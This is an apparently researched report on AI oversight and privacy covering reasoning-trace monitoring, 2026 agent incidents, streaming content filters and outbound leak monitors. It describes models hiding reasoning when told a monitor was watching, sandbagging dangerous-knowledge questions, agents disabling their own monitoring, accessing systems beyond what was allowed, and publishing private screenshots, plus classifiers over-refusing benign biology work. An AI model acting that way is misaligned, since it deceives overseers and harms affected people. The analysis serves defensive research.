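Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue for reading traces. The paper's co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They point out that misbehaving models often state their plans in the trace, in phrases such as "Let's sabotage". One model wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A reader can tell from that sentence that the model was hijacked, but could not tell from the record of the transfer alone.

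Part of their argument rests on how language models work. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information can't return to an earlier layer. If a calculation has too many successive steps for one pass, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace and read them back. So if a harmful plan needs long reasoning, some of that reasoning must appear in the trace. For simpler plans, overseers depend on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, which is less reliable.

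Korbak and colleagues stress that even when a model must write out its reasoning to complete a task, the trace may omit the incriminating part or use words in ways that people can't understand. They warn that developers could easily destroy the value of traces. Earlier work at OpenAI found that penalising a model when a monitor objects to its trace can teach it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Training a model to write shorter or more polite traces might have a similar effect, and so might new designs that let models reason without words.

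### How informative current traces are

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, tested whether models could follow instructions about their own reasoning traces, such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them only 5% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this as good news, because a model that can't control its trace will have trouble hiding things from a monitor. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI also reaffirmed a commitment not to train its frontier models directly on what their traces contain.

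That reassurance no longer holds for OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction about its trace in 60.9% of them. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. When told to think about something else, Astra filled its trace with a description of a sunlit desk and a mug and still answered a history question correctly.

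OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, and it is still investigating why control increased during training. Avoiding such pressure may still be wise, but it wasn't enough to keep control low.

Astra's traces also contained less evidence than Sol's when nobody asked Astra to hide anything. On average across OpenAI's tests, and for most trace lengths, a monitor that read only the trace got less information about Astra's behaviour than about Sol's. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly empty. In a few tests, Astra's traces were less informative even when they were as long as Sol's.

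In a separate test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy file store. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, the trace monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added one message saying that a monitor was reading the reasoning, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks then had no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack.

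Other tests support Korbak and colleagues' argument about long reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard maths problems during coding jobs and hide the answers in its code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to its reasoning trace and actions always detected the extra work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could disguise long reasoning as ordinary text about something else.

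However, the range of tasks that need written reasoning is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated how hard a maths problem Astra can solve without a reasoning trace, using a scale based on time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

Most of the evasion tests told the model to misbehave, so they measure ability more than inclination. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Greater control over traces doesn't always coincide with less informative traces. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and informativeness across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the type of instruction and the test. Developers therefore need to measure directly how informative traces are.

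### Influences that a necessary trace omits

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trace reveals what influenced an answer when the model couldn't have reached that answer without the trace. In one task, models diagnosed difficult medical cases, and the researchers compared results with and without a single detail, such as the patient's sex.

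Let p be the share of correct diagnoses when the record includes the detail, and q the share when it doesn't. If p is larger than q, the detail influenced at least this fraction of the correct diagnoses:

R = (p − q) / p.

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it. Then R = 0.1/0.5, or 20%, so at least 20% of the traces that lead to correct diagnoses should mention the detail's influence. If only 2% do, the traces reveal at most a tenth of what they should. The calculation assumes that adding the detail doesn't make the model more likely to reach the right diagnosis from the other evidence alone.

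To make sure the model needed its reasoning trace, Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without the trace. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

The four models came from the open Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, and the tasks were harmless. Bürger and colleagues still expect traces to reveal behaviour that itself needs many consecutive steps. But many leaks need very little reasoning. The booking agent could signal a diagnostic group by choosing one of four appointments, and that choice might never appear in the trace, even if the rest of the booking required a long one.

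A trace that mentions the secret can also mislead a monitor. Many of the agents in AgentTell noted that a fact was private and then revealed it with a click.

### Where privacy and oversight conflict

For privacy, the best trace is short, free of personal data and hidden, because intruders or courts may obtain any stored copy. Overseers, however, want a complete, unedited trace because they can't know in advance which sentence will matter.

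Monitoring and privacy conflict over how long reasoning traces should be. Longer traces generally gave monitors more evidence in OpenAI's tests, but they contained more private data in Green and colleagues' tests.

Training models to keep secrets out of their traces can make them less accurate. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained six small models to follow instructions about how they reason, such as using bullet points or imitating Albert Einstein. None of the training examples concerned privacy, but most of the models became much better at obeying privacy instructions. For the largest Qwen model, the privacy score for traces in a password test rose from 12% to 90%, while accuracy on maths problems fell from 45% to 28%.

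A model needs much the same skill to leave a password out of its reasoning trace when told to as it does to avoid the word "chromosome". Privacy researchers want to strengthen that skill, while oversight researchers consider it a warning sign. Puerto and colleagues acknowledge the concern, but reply that they didn't reward any model for fooling a monitor and that they trained on example traces instead of using reinforcement learning, which they consider riskier. This is a reasonable precaution, but they didn't test whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour in the trained models' traces.

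Korbak and colleagues warn that showing traces to users could backfire, because companies would then want to train models to produce traces that look safe, to avoid embarrassment. They do not recommend for or against showing traces, but their warning gives overseers a reason to keep raw traces from the public, as privacy also requires.

### Full traces for the monitor, summaries for everyone else

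OpenAI already uses a version of this compromise. Its monitoring system reads the full trace and actions whenever Astra uses tools, while customers can get only a summary. The model can finish its work with the original text, which avoids the main drawback Green and colleagues found when they cleaned traces. The company could then remove private values from any copy it stores.

Replacing values with placeholders should preserve much of the evidence. "Put the diagnosis in the notes so the contractor sees it" is incriminating whether or not it names the diagnosis. However, an investigator might need the actual value to recognise a coded form of it elsewhere. The filters that Ahrend and colleagues tested would also leave some private data in the trace. None of these studies measured how well a monitor works on a redacted trace.

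It is harder to decide how long to keep the original. Deleting it as soon as the monitor has read it protects the patient, but investigators who later suspect a slow leak would have nothing to re-examine. Keeping only the runs that the monitor flags would store less data, but would discard the runs it wrongly passed. In one of OpenAI's tests, models deliberately gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge, and the first layer of the company's production monitor caught almost none of them, even with the full record.

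Hiding the trace also doesn't make it secure. Its contents can appear in the answer, an attacker may extract them, and credentials have turned up in published encrypted traces. A summary of the trace could also leak private data, because the model that writes it reads that data too. These studies did not test how much of that data ends up in summaries.

The compromise's greatest weakness is that the provider still controls the evidence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that what a monitor can detect depends on both the information it receives and the model that interprets it, so an outsider with only a summary may reach a different conclusion. Even professional evaluators have limited access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see Astra's traces for two days. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

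The arrangement still protects privacy better than giving everyone the full trace, and it leaves more evidence than deleting traces unread. Outside evaluators could check the provider's monitoring if they had secure access to a sample of full traces, preferably from tests with invented patients. A clinic that runs an open-weight model can monitor the full traces itself, but it also has to protect them.

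## Cases from deployed systems

Most of the agents in the tests so far handled invented records. In several cases that came to light in 2026, agents exposed real data or acted on real websites without anyone noticing. A filter on the final answer would not have checked the outputs involved, which were encrypted reasoning, screenshots and a web form.

### Secrets in published agent logs

Coding agent software saves a log of each session, and developers often post these logs in public code repositories. The logs can include an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning trace, which the developers can't read.

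Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) examined 315,320 of these encrypted blocks from public repositories and recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal information (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*). At least 95 of the credentials (62 API keys and 33 passwords) came from genuine user sessions, as did 30 personal email addresses.

Anyone could download the logs. The encryption hid the secrets from the developers, who had the best chance of removing them, but didn't reliably hide them from outsiders. Some developers cleaned their logs before posting them but missed secrets in the part they couldn't read. Some of the personal information came from the model's memory and had never appeared in the user's input. Similarly, the clinic's saved note about a patient's heart failure could appear in the reasoning for an unrelated task, and an engineer posting that log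 would have no reason to look for it.

Each secret became public when the developer posted the log, and nothing would have alerted the developer afterwards. The paper appeared in August 2026, after its authors informed the providers.

The recovered text could contain errors, since the researchers had no originals to compare it with. In a controlled test on 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text usually closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the providers reported. This is good evidence that the text is accurate overall, but it can't confirm that any particular password is exact.

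The figures amount to about one credential for every 1,700 blocks. A long session can contain many blocks, so the rate per session is probably higher. The rate applies only to developers who publish their logs, who may be more or less careful than others.

Panfilov and colleagues propose both cryptographic fixes and changes to the providers' systems. For example, a provider could decrypt a block only in the conversation and for the model that produced it. Most providers are less strict, which lets a customer switch models mid-conversation without losing the earlier reasoning. A provider could also keep the traces on its own servers instead of sending them to customers, but it would have to pay for the storage and protect another collection of private data.

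Because decryption happens on the provider's servers, a stricter rule could also protect logs that are already public, but it would not protect secrets that someone had already extracted. A developer who has posted a log should therefore replace every credential the agent handled, even after deleting the log.

### Screenshots in public repositories

Developers often ask a coding agent to change how a page looks and to attach before-and-after screenshots so that colleagues can review the change. People can upload these images to GitHub, a code-sharing site, through a web browser. Agents use text commands, which offered no way to upload images. Many agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository and linked to them from the private repository they were working in.

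Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, reports that anyone on the internet could open more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent fixed an internal billing screen and posted screenshots that showed a utility company's billing records. Images from a financial firm included a withdrawal screen for a named client.

The companies' security teams mostly missed the images because of where the agents had put them. In 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, so a scan of the company's own account would not have covered it. Scanners also read only text, not the contents of pictures. Some images were attached to a software release, which leaves the repository's list of files looking empty.

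The manufacturer's images were still public when Glow contacted the company. At a software vendor, agents began posting screenshots in early July. Glow started notifying affected organisations on September 9, so some images may have been public for about two months.

At the software vendor, one agent's workaround also became standard practice. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of reusable instructions, and applied it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers used gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, an agent had found the tool on its own.

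Glow reproduced the leak with Anthropic's coding agent, using the Claude Opus 5 model and a private version of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted that the repository was private and that GitHub couldn't show reviewers an image stored there. It then created a public repository, which it called "the only way" to meet the request. It considered whether the reviewers could see the images, but apparently not who else could. As in the AgentTell experiments, the agent made the disclosure even though it had the facts it needed to recognise it as one.

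In the passage Glow published, the agent describes the new repository as already created. A monitor that read only this explanation would have been too late to prevent the upload, though someone could still have removed the images within minutes. To prevent the leak, a monitor would have had to check the command that created a public repository.

Glow sells security products, so it benefits if companies believe the problem is large. It doesn't name the affected organisations, which makes its count hard for outsiders to check. The average is about 43 images per organisation, but one vendor's agents posted more than a thousand, so the total is a poor guide to how badly a typical company was affected. The explanation of how the leak happens is more convincing than the count, because anyone with a coding agent and a private repository can test it.

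Glow advises companies to start with the contributors to their private code and search their personal accounts, including those of former employees. This would find more of the images, but it would also require employers to inspect accounts they don't own. A simpler safeguard would be to give agents an approved, private place to put screenshots. The agents in these cases were trying to complete a reasonable request, and they would have had less reason to put the screenshots elsewhere.

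### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during one of Anthropic's own tests, which involved no customers. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a tip form, which the model filled in and submitted.

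In a homicide tip to Philadelphia police, Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Claude invented the tip, so this was a failure of oversight and not a leaked secret.

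The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The tip was also in a transcript of one of Anthropic's tests, but the company didn't discover it until September 28. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" ones until last.

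The police learned of the tip on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. Anthropic gives the date as October 8 and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

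Reading the transcript sooner would have helped only if the reviewer knew what to look for. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and any "destructive" submission, but did not forbid submitting forms. A monitor that checked each tool call against those rules might have allowed the tip, because it would have had to classify a false witness statement as "destructive" to block it. A rule requiring approval before submitting any form would have been easier to apply.

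The delay may have allowed later form submissions. Novaknown, citing press reports, describes 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the US State Department, which processed none of them. One dates from May and the other 19 from August, when the Philadelphia tip was still unread. Anthropic might have restricted form submissions before August if someone had read the July transcript within days.

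Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places the tip among several kinds of unintended action and describes their real-world impact as minimal. The company thinks the model was only producing example text and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but the police received a first-person statement that wasn't marked as an example. The impact was small partly because a spam filter happened to catch the message.

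Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour. It has also built blocking tools, which stopped all of the described cases in the company's tests. This shows that the tools work on cases their designers already knew about, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop actions nobody has thought of yet.

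Anthropic could investigate only because it had kept the transcript. If it had deleted records after 30 days, as OpenAI does with its compliance logs, the transcript would have been gone about six weeks before Anthropic found the tip. A company that wants short retention for privacy therefore has to read its records sooner.

Reading outputs promptly also requires a working monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A monitor should therefore run outside the code, settings and accounts that the agent can change, and the agent should not be able to access its logs.

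### Which cases come to light

Anthropic's search for earlier incidents shows that a company can easily miss a case even when it is looking for one. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

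Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these three incidents by using an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August only because it was preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

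Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search. Suppose the search has the same chance, r, of catching each incident, independently of the others. Its chance of catching all four is

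r⁴.

If r is 0.5, the chance of finding all four incidents is about 6%, so the search probably doesn't miss half of all incidents. But if r is 0.8, the chance is 41%, so a search that misses one incident in five could easily have found all four. These four may also have been easier to find than others, because they all came from tests built by one outside partner and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search.

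The number of reported cases also depends on how serious an event must be to count. Anthropic published the results of this search on September 9 and found the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The findings don't conflict, because the company considers the tip much less severe than the four break-ins. But a count of serious incidents by the company's standard would leave out the tip, which the police considered serious enough to criticise in public.

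This selection makes it impossible to work out how common leaks are by counting reports. If N leaks occur, people notice a share d of them, and companies or researchers publish a share p of those, then

number of published cases = N × d × p.

Ten published cases could mean 20 leaks if people notice half of all leaks and publish every one they notice, or 10,000 leaks if they notice 1% and publish a tenth of those. Nobody has good estimates of the share noticed or the share published for AI agents. Laboratory tests avoid this problem because researchers know how many runs they made, but the leak rates they measure depend on tasks and records that the researchers invented.

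A single well-documented case can still show that a leak is possible in practice. The screenshots show that coding agents do publish internal material during ordinary work, and the recovered passwords show that encrypted reasoning can expose real credentials. A company can justify closing a path that has already leaked customers' data without knowing how often it leaks, particularly when the fix is easy.

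Selection also hides successful monitoring. If a filter blocks a password before it leaves the company, there is rarely a public report, so these cases can't show that monitors usually fail. The reported delays are just as hard to generalise from, because they leave out leaks caught within minutes and leaks from 2026 that nobody will discover for years.

The public record is probably least complete for models with aims of their own. The agents that posted screenshots left them under ordinary names on a public website, and the false tip was in plain English in a stored transcript. In both cases, the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task and to have made no effort to hide what they did. A model that wanted to hide a leak would probably choose a less visible route, so the lack of a publicly known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

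## Tests of checking text while it is being streamed

When a chatbot streams an answer, an overseer has about a second to catch a mistake, because the user reads each piece as it arrives. By comparison, Anthropic took 72 days to find a false tip that its model had sent to the police.

Most content filters judge a complete response. A company can hold the response until the filter finishes, which makes every user wait, or show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it. The second option creates what Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call an "exposure window".

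### Text that the user has already read

If the clinic's assistant tells a caller that Mrs Lee has heart failure, deleting the sentence two seconds later doesn't make the caller forget it. Software may also have acted on the sentence, for example by reading it aloud or forwarding it as a text message, which can't be undone.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that classifiers can stop a Claude response partway through. In its sample reply, the partial text remains beside the refusal notice. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard such text, so the developer's own software has to remove it from the screen.

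A developer can also have a second model take over after a refusal. If the developer requested a streamed response, the first model's partial text stays on the screen and the second model continues from it. Without streaming, the customer never receives the partial text.

### How much gets through

Suppose a model writes r tokens per second, a filter checks the text every n tokens, and each verdict takes d seconds. If the problem starts at the beginning of a block, the user sees that whole block and whatever the model writes while the filter is deciding:

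most tokens seen before a stop = n + r × d.

If a system streams 50 tokens per second, checks the text every 40 tokens and takes 0.3 seconds to reach a verdict, a user can see up to 40 + 15 = 55 tokens, or about 40 English words, before the check can stop the stream. That is enough to reveal a diagnosis, since "Mrs Lee has heart failure" is five words long.

The company can instead hold each block until the filter clears it. The first text then appears after n/r + d = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 seconds. Later blocks follow every 0.8 seconds, so the delay doesn't grow. The table compares the options for a 500-token response, ignoring the time the model needs to read the prompt.

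| Method | Most tokens seen before a stop | Time until the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Show at once, check the complete response | 500 | 0.02 seconds |
| Show at once, check every 40 tokens | 55 | 0.02 seconds |
| Hold the complete response | 0 | 10.3 seconds |
| Hold each block of 40 tokens | 0 | 1.1 seconds |
| Hold each token, with a verdict in 0.01 seconds | 0 | 0.03 seconds |

The zeros depend on the filter detecting the problem as soon as it begins. If the filter needs a second block to detect it, the first 40 tokens are already on the screen by then.

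Frequent checks also give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 12 checks would stop about 1.2% of harmless responses and 500 checks would stop about 39%. The real increase would be smaller because successive checks of one response cover much of the same text, but a filter that checks every token still needs a very low false-alarm rate.

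*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before releasing it. *SentGuard* (2026) checks sentence by sentence. By stopping unsafe responses early, it saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

### Learning to judge unfinished text

A filter trained on complete responses tends to do badly on fragments. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Streaming Content Monitor, which is built to judge each token as the model writes it.

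They needed examples that showed where in each response the harm was, so they assembled about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses, including 12,837 harmful responses. A language model labelled each sentence. A simple rule then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and skipped words such as prepositions. The rule is crude because it would mark "kitchen" as well as "poisons" in a sentence about mixing poisons in a kitchen.

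During training, one scorer rates each token from the prompt and the text so far, while another rates the complete response. Let c_hol be the second scorer's probability that the response is harmful, and c_tok the highest score of any single token. Training pushes up the value of

1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok,

which is low only when the response looks harmful as a whole but none of its tokens does. With c_hol at 0.9 and c_tok at 0.2, the value is 0.28. Raising c_tok to 0.95 lifts it to about 0.96. The aim is to give the token scorer some sense of how a response is likely to end. Li and colleagues remove the second scorer after training.

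The monitor stops a response after flagging k tokens. A higher k means fewer false alarms but more misses. Over the range tested, increasing k raised precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

The table compares the monitor with ordinary filters built on the same Qwen models. The score is F1, averaged over harmful and harmless responses.

| Model size | Ordinary filter, complete response | Ordinary filter, unfinished text | Streaming Content Monitor |
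|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The monitor nearly matched the full-response filter at the two smaller sizes. It beat the filter at the largest size, 7 billion parameters, largely because that filter did worse on complete responses than the smaller ones did. A full-response filter still had the best result in the table.

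On average, the monitor detected harm after the first 18% of a response's tokens. Harmful responses in the dataset averaged about 416 words, so a user might read about 75 words before the monitor stopped the response. Harmful words were spread fairly evenly throughout the responses, so some would be among those 75.

The largest version also stopped 2.3% of harmless responses, which would annoy users of a public chatbot. However, more than a third of the harmless responses in the dataset answered harmful prompts, and these are harder to judge than ordinary conversation.

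### Forecasting where a response is heading

StreamGuard, a system that Kavumba and colleagues published in April 2026, estimates the danger of the text likely to come next. For example, the opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most ways of finishing it do.

To create the training signal, they took an unfinished response and had four language models each write four continuations. A separate safety model scored the 16 finished responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average became the target:

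target = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₆) / 16.

If 14 continuations score 1 and two score 0, the target is their average, 0.875. An opening whose continuations are usually harmless gets a low target, even if the original response later turned harmful. StreamGuard learns to predict this average directly, so it doesn't have to write continuations when it is in use.

The largest version of StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses, intervened late in 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard of the same size that looks for the point where text has already become unsafe, intervened on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless responses that resemble unsafe ones, about the same rate as Qwen3Guard-Stream.

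When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average, on-time interventions rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on the harmless set rose to 6.8%.

An intervention counts as "on time" if it comes before the end of the first unsafe sentence, because the benchmark doesn't mark the exact word where the danger begins. A user could therefore read nearly all of that sentence before an on-time intervention. A single sentence is enough to disclose a diagnosis, though one from a long set of bomb-making instructions may be of little use to anyone.

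The guards in this study took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A model writing 50 tokens per second takes 20 milliseconds per token, so very little text would appear during each decision. StreamGuard waits for two unsafe predictions in a row, which exposes one more token. Most of the remaining exposure comes from the text a guard must process before it can detect the problem.

### Classifiers at the leading laboratories

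*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first streaming classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Refusals of harmless queries were much more common for some subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.5% of the questions in one chemistry test and 26% of those in a harder one.

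*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage replacement that uses less compute. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, scores the text as the model generates it. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the prompt and response together, and the system combines the two scores.

During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 escalations ended in a refusal. Anthropic says the system requires roughly 1% more computation. In the paper, the 0.05% covers all refused queries, so the share of harmless queries refused was probably no higher, although Anthropic also describes the figure as refusals of harmless queries.

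The probe also had to learn to score unfinished text. Two responses can share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. If the training data labels only whole exchanges, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight in training to tokens that the probe already gives high harm scores, so it can rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one stray high score doesn't stop a response.

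Averaging token scores works better for pages of technical instructions than for short secrets. Suppose the three tokens of a password each score 5 and the 13 tokens before them each score −3. The average is (15 − 39)/16 = −1.5, and a negative score means the probe classifies the text as harmless. The deployed version uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

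Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts to get past the complete system. This is strong evidence that the system resists people trying to extract weapons information, but weaker evidence about how much text they can read before the system stops each response. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on recorded attacks, they counted an attack as blocked if the classifier fired anywhere in the response, which they acknowledge may understate the attackers' success.

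The false-alarm rate also depends on what a company chooses to block. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. An update in August cut biology interventions by about 85%.

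Averages like these hide large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. A clinic would have run into the original classifiers far more often than a law firm would.

OpenAI has warned of similar problems with Astra. According to the technology news site Notebookcheck, Astra's safeguards can slow, pause or end harmless tasks, including long-running ones. ChatGPT users can review the flagged action, but a task run through the developer interface stops. If the booking agent stopped after cancelling an old appointment and before making the new one, the patient would have no appointment.

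*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google, 2026) studied probes on prompts instead of streamed answers. It notes that using a comparable model to monitor every exchange could double the cost, while a probe costs far less. But probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which is a serious weakness when the system being monitored is an agent, because agents' trajectories can be very long.

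### Tool-call arguments

A program should never execute a tool call that the model is still writing, because an unfinished argument can look valid but mean something different from the finished one. For example, "Delete /records/2019" could be the start of "Delete /records/2019-drafts".

Waiting for a tool call's complete argument before checking it adds little delay, because the tool can't run without the complete argument anyway. At 50 tokens per second, a 60-token call takes 1.2 seconds to write. A check at the end adds 0.3 seconds and finishes before any part of the call takes effect. These times don't measure the check's accuracy. If a developer chooses to show the user a draft email as the model writes it, that display carries the same risk as any other streamed text.

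When a classifier stops one model and another takes over, Anthropic instructs developers to drop any tool calls that the first model had asked their own software to make. Calls to tools on Anthropic's servers stay in the conversation if they have already returned a result. Deleting a search query at that point, for example, would not recall it, because it has already been sent.

### Facts that are private only to some readers

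These tests mostly use text that is harmful no matter who reads it, whereas "Mrs Lee has heart failure" is a leak only if it reaches the wrong person. The Streaming Content Monitor and StreamGuard base their scores only on the prompt and the response so far, so unless the prompt identifies the reader, they would give that sentence the same score for every reader.

Careless disclosures usually follow ordinary requests, but only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses in Li and colleagues' training data followed a harmless prompt. A filter that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would have caught 98.8% of the harmful responses, although about a third of its alarms would have been false. The monitor is far more precise, so it must also use the response, but its high recall is weak evidence that it would catch leaks that follow a harmless prompt.

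One of Anthropic's current classifiers helps keep Claude's internal reasoning secret by blocking requests to reproduce it in an answer. The same rule applies to every customer, so the classifier doesn't need to identify the reader.

The clinic could use a simpler method for known values. Its software tracks who has logged in and which records that person may see. It can pause the stream whenever the latest characters match the beginning of a forbidden value, such as a patient number, and release them if the next characters break the match. The delay would be too short to notice. Paraphrases would still get through, as they did when AgentLeak relied on exact matching.

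Stopping mid-sentence can also reveal the blocked fact. If the assistant writes "Her HIV test came back" and then breaks off, the reader can guess the next word. The system could avoid this by holding each sentence until a filter clears it and replacing any blocked sentence with a neutral one. A 25-token sentence takes half a second to write, so if the filter takes 0.3 seconds to check it, the reader would wait 0.8 seconds for the first sentence.

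## Tests of monitors on tool calls, logs and outgoing messages

A user reads a streamed answer as it appears, but a tool call has no effect until software runs it, so a monitor can check it first. Developers can choose among four designs: reviewing the record of the whole run, scanning outgoing text for secrets, labeling private data and tracking where it goes, or passing all outgoing messages through one monitor that limits how much information each one can carry.

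Two leaks from the clinic show how the designs differ. In one, the assistant copies a diagnosis into an email to an outside contractor. In the other, it signals the patient's diagnostic group by choosing one of four free appointments in a calendar that the contractor can read.

### Reviewing the whole run

A reviewer with the complete trajectory has the most evidence. They can compare a file the agent opened early with an email it sent much later, and read any reasoning in between. The reviewer is often another language model, like the grader that read email arguments for the Singapore and Korean institutes. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems that use a model to trace information through an agent's record.

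Recognising a risky action is easier than showing that private information reached it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) builds a benchmark around this difference. Its 13 families of cases include direct copying, rewording over several steps, information that only influences the agent's choices, and information that reappears in a later session. The appointment signal is an example of influence. A reviewer would see nothing odd in one booking, but could find the pattern by comparing hundreds of bookings with the patients' diagnoses, as long as the code stayed the same.

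The main weakness of this design is that the email has already been sent by the time a reviewer has the complete record. Even a review one minute later can only limit the damage.

### Scanning outgoing text

A scanner at the boundary can block a message before it leaves, but only if it recognises the secret. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tested how well scanners do this when several agents share one context. Four small open models worked in sequence as planner, researcher, coder and executor, and each could read everything the earlier ones had written. The 2,000 invented tasks gave them access to a company's files containing 40 passwords, keys and other secrets.

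With no defence, 71.2% of tasks leaked at least one secret. The rate was 70.4% when the request put little pressure on the agents and 73.5% when it explicitly asked for credentials. When agents share a context, a secret has repeated chances to leak. If each of three later agents has an independent 20% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

| Defence | Tasks that still leaked |
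|---|---|
| None | 71.2% |
| Presidio, which finds personal data | 65.8% |
| TruffleHog, which finds credentials | 64.2% |
| Rule-based filter | 63.1% |
| Language model as judge | 63.1% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 49.3% |
| detect-secrets, which finds credentials | 43.3% |
| Classifier based on decision trees | 19.2% |
| Model that labels suspicious passages | 15.0% |
| PRISM | 0.0% |

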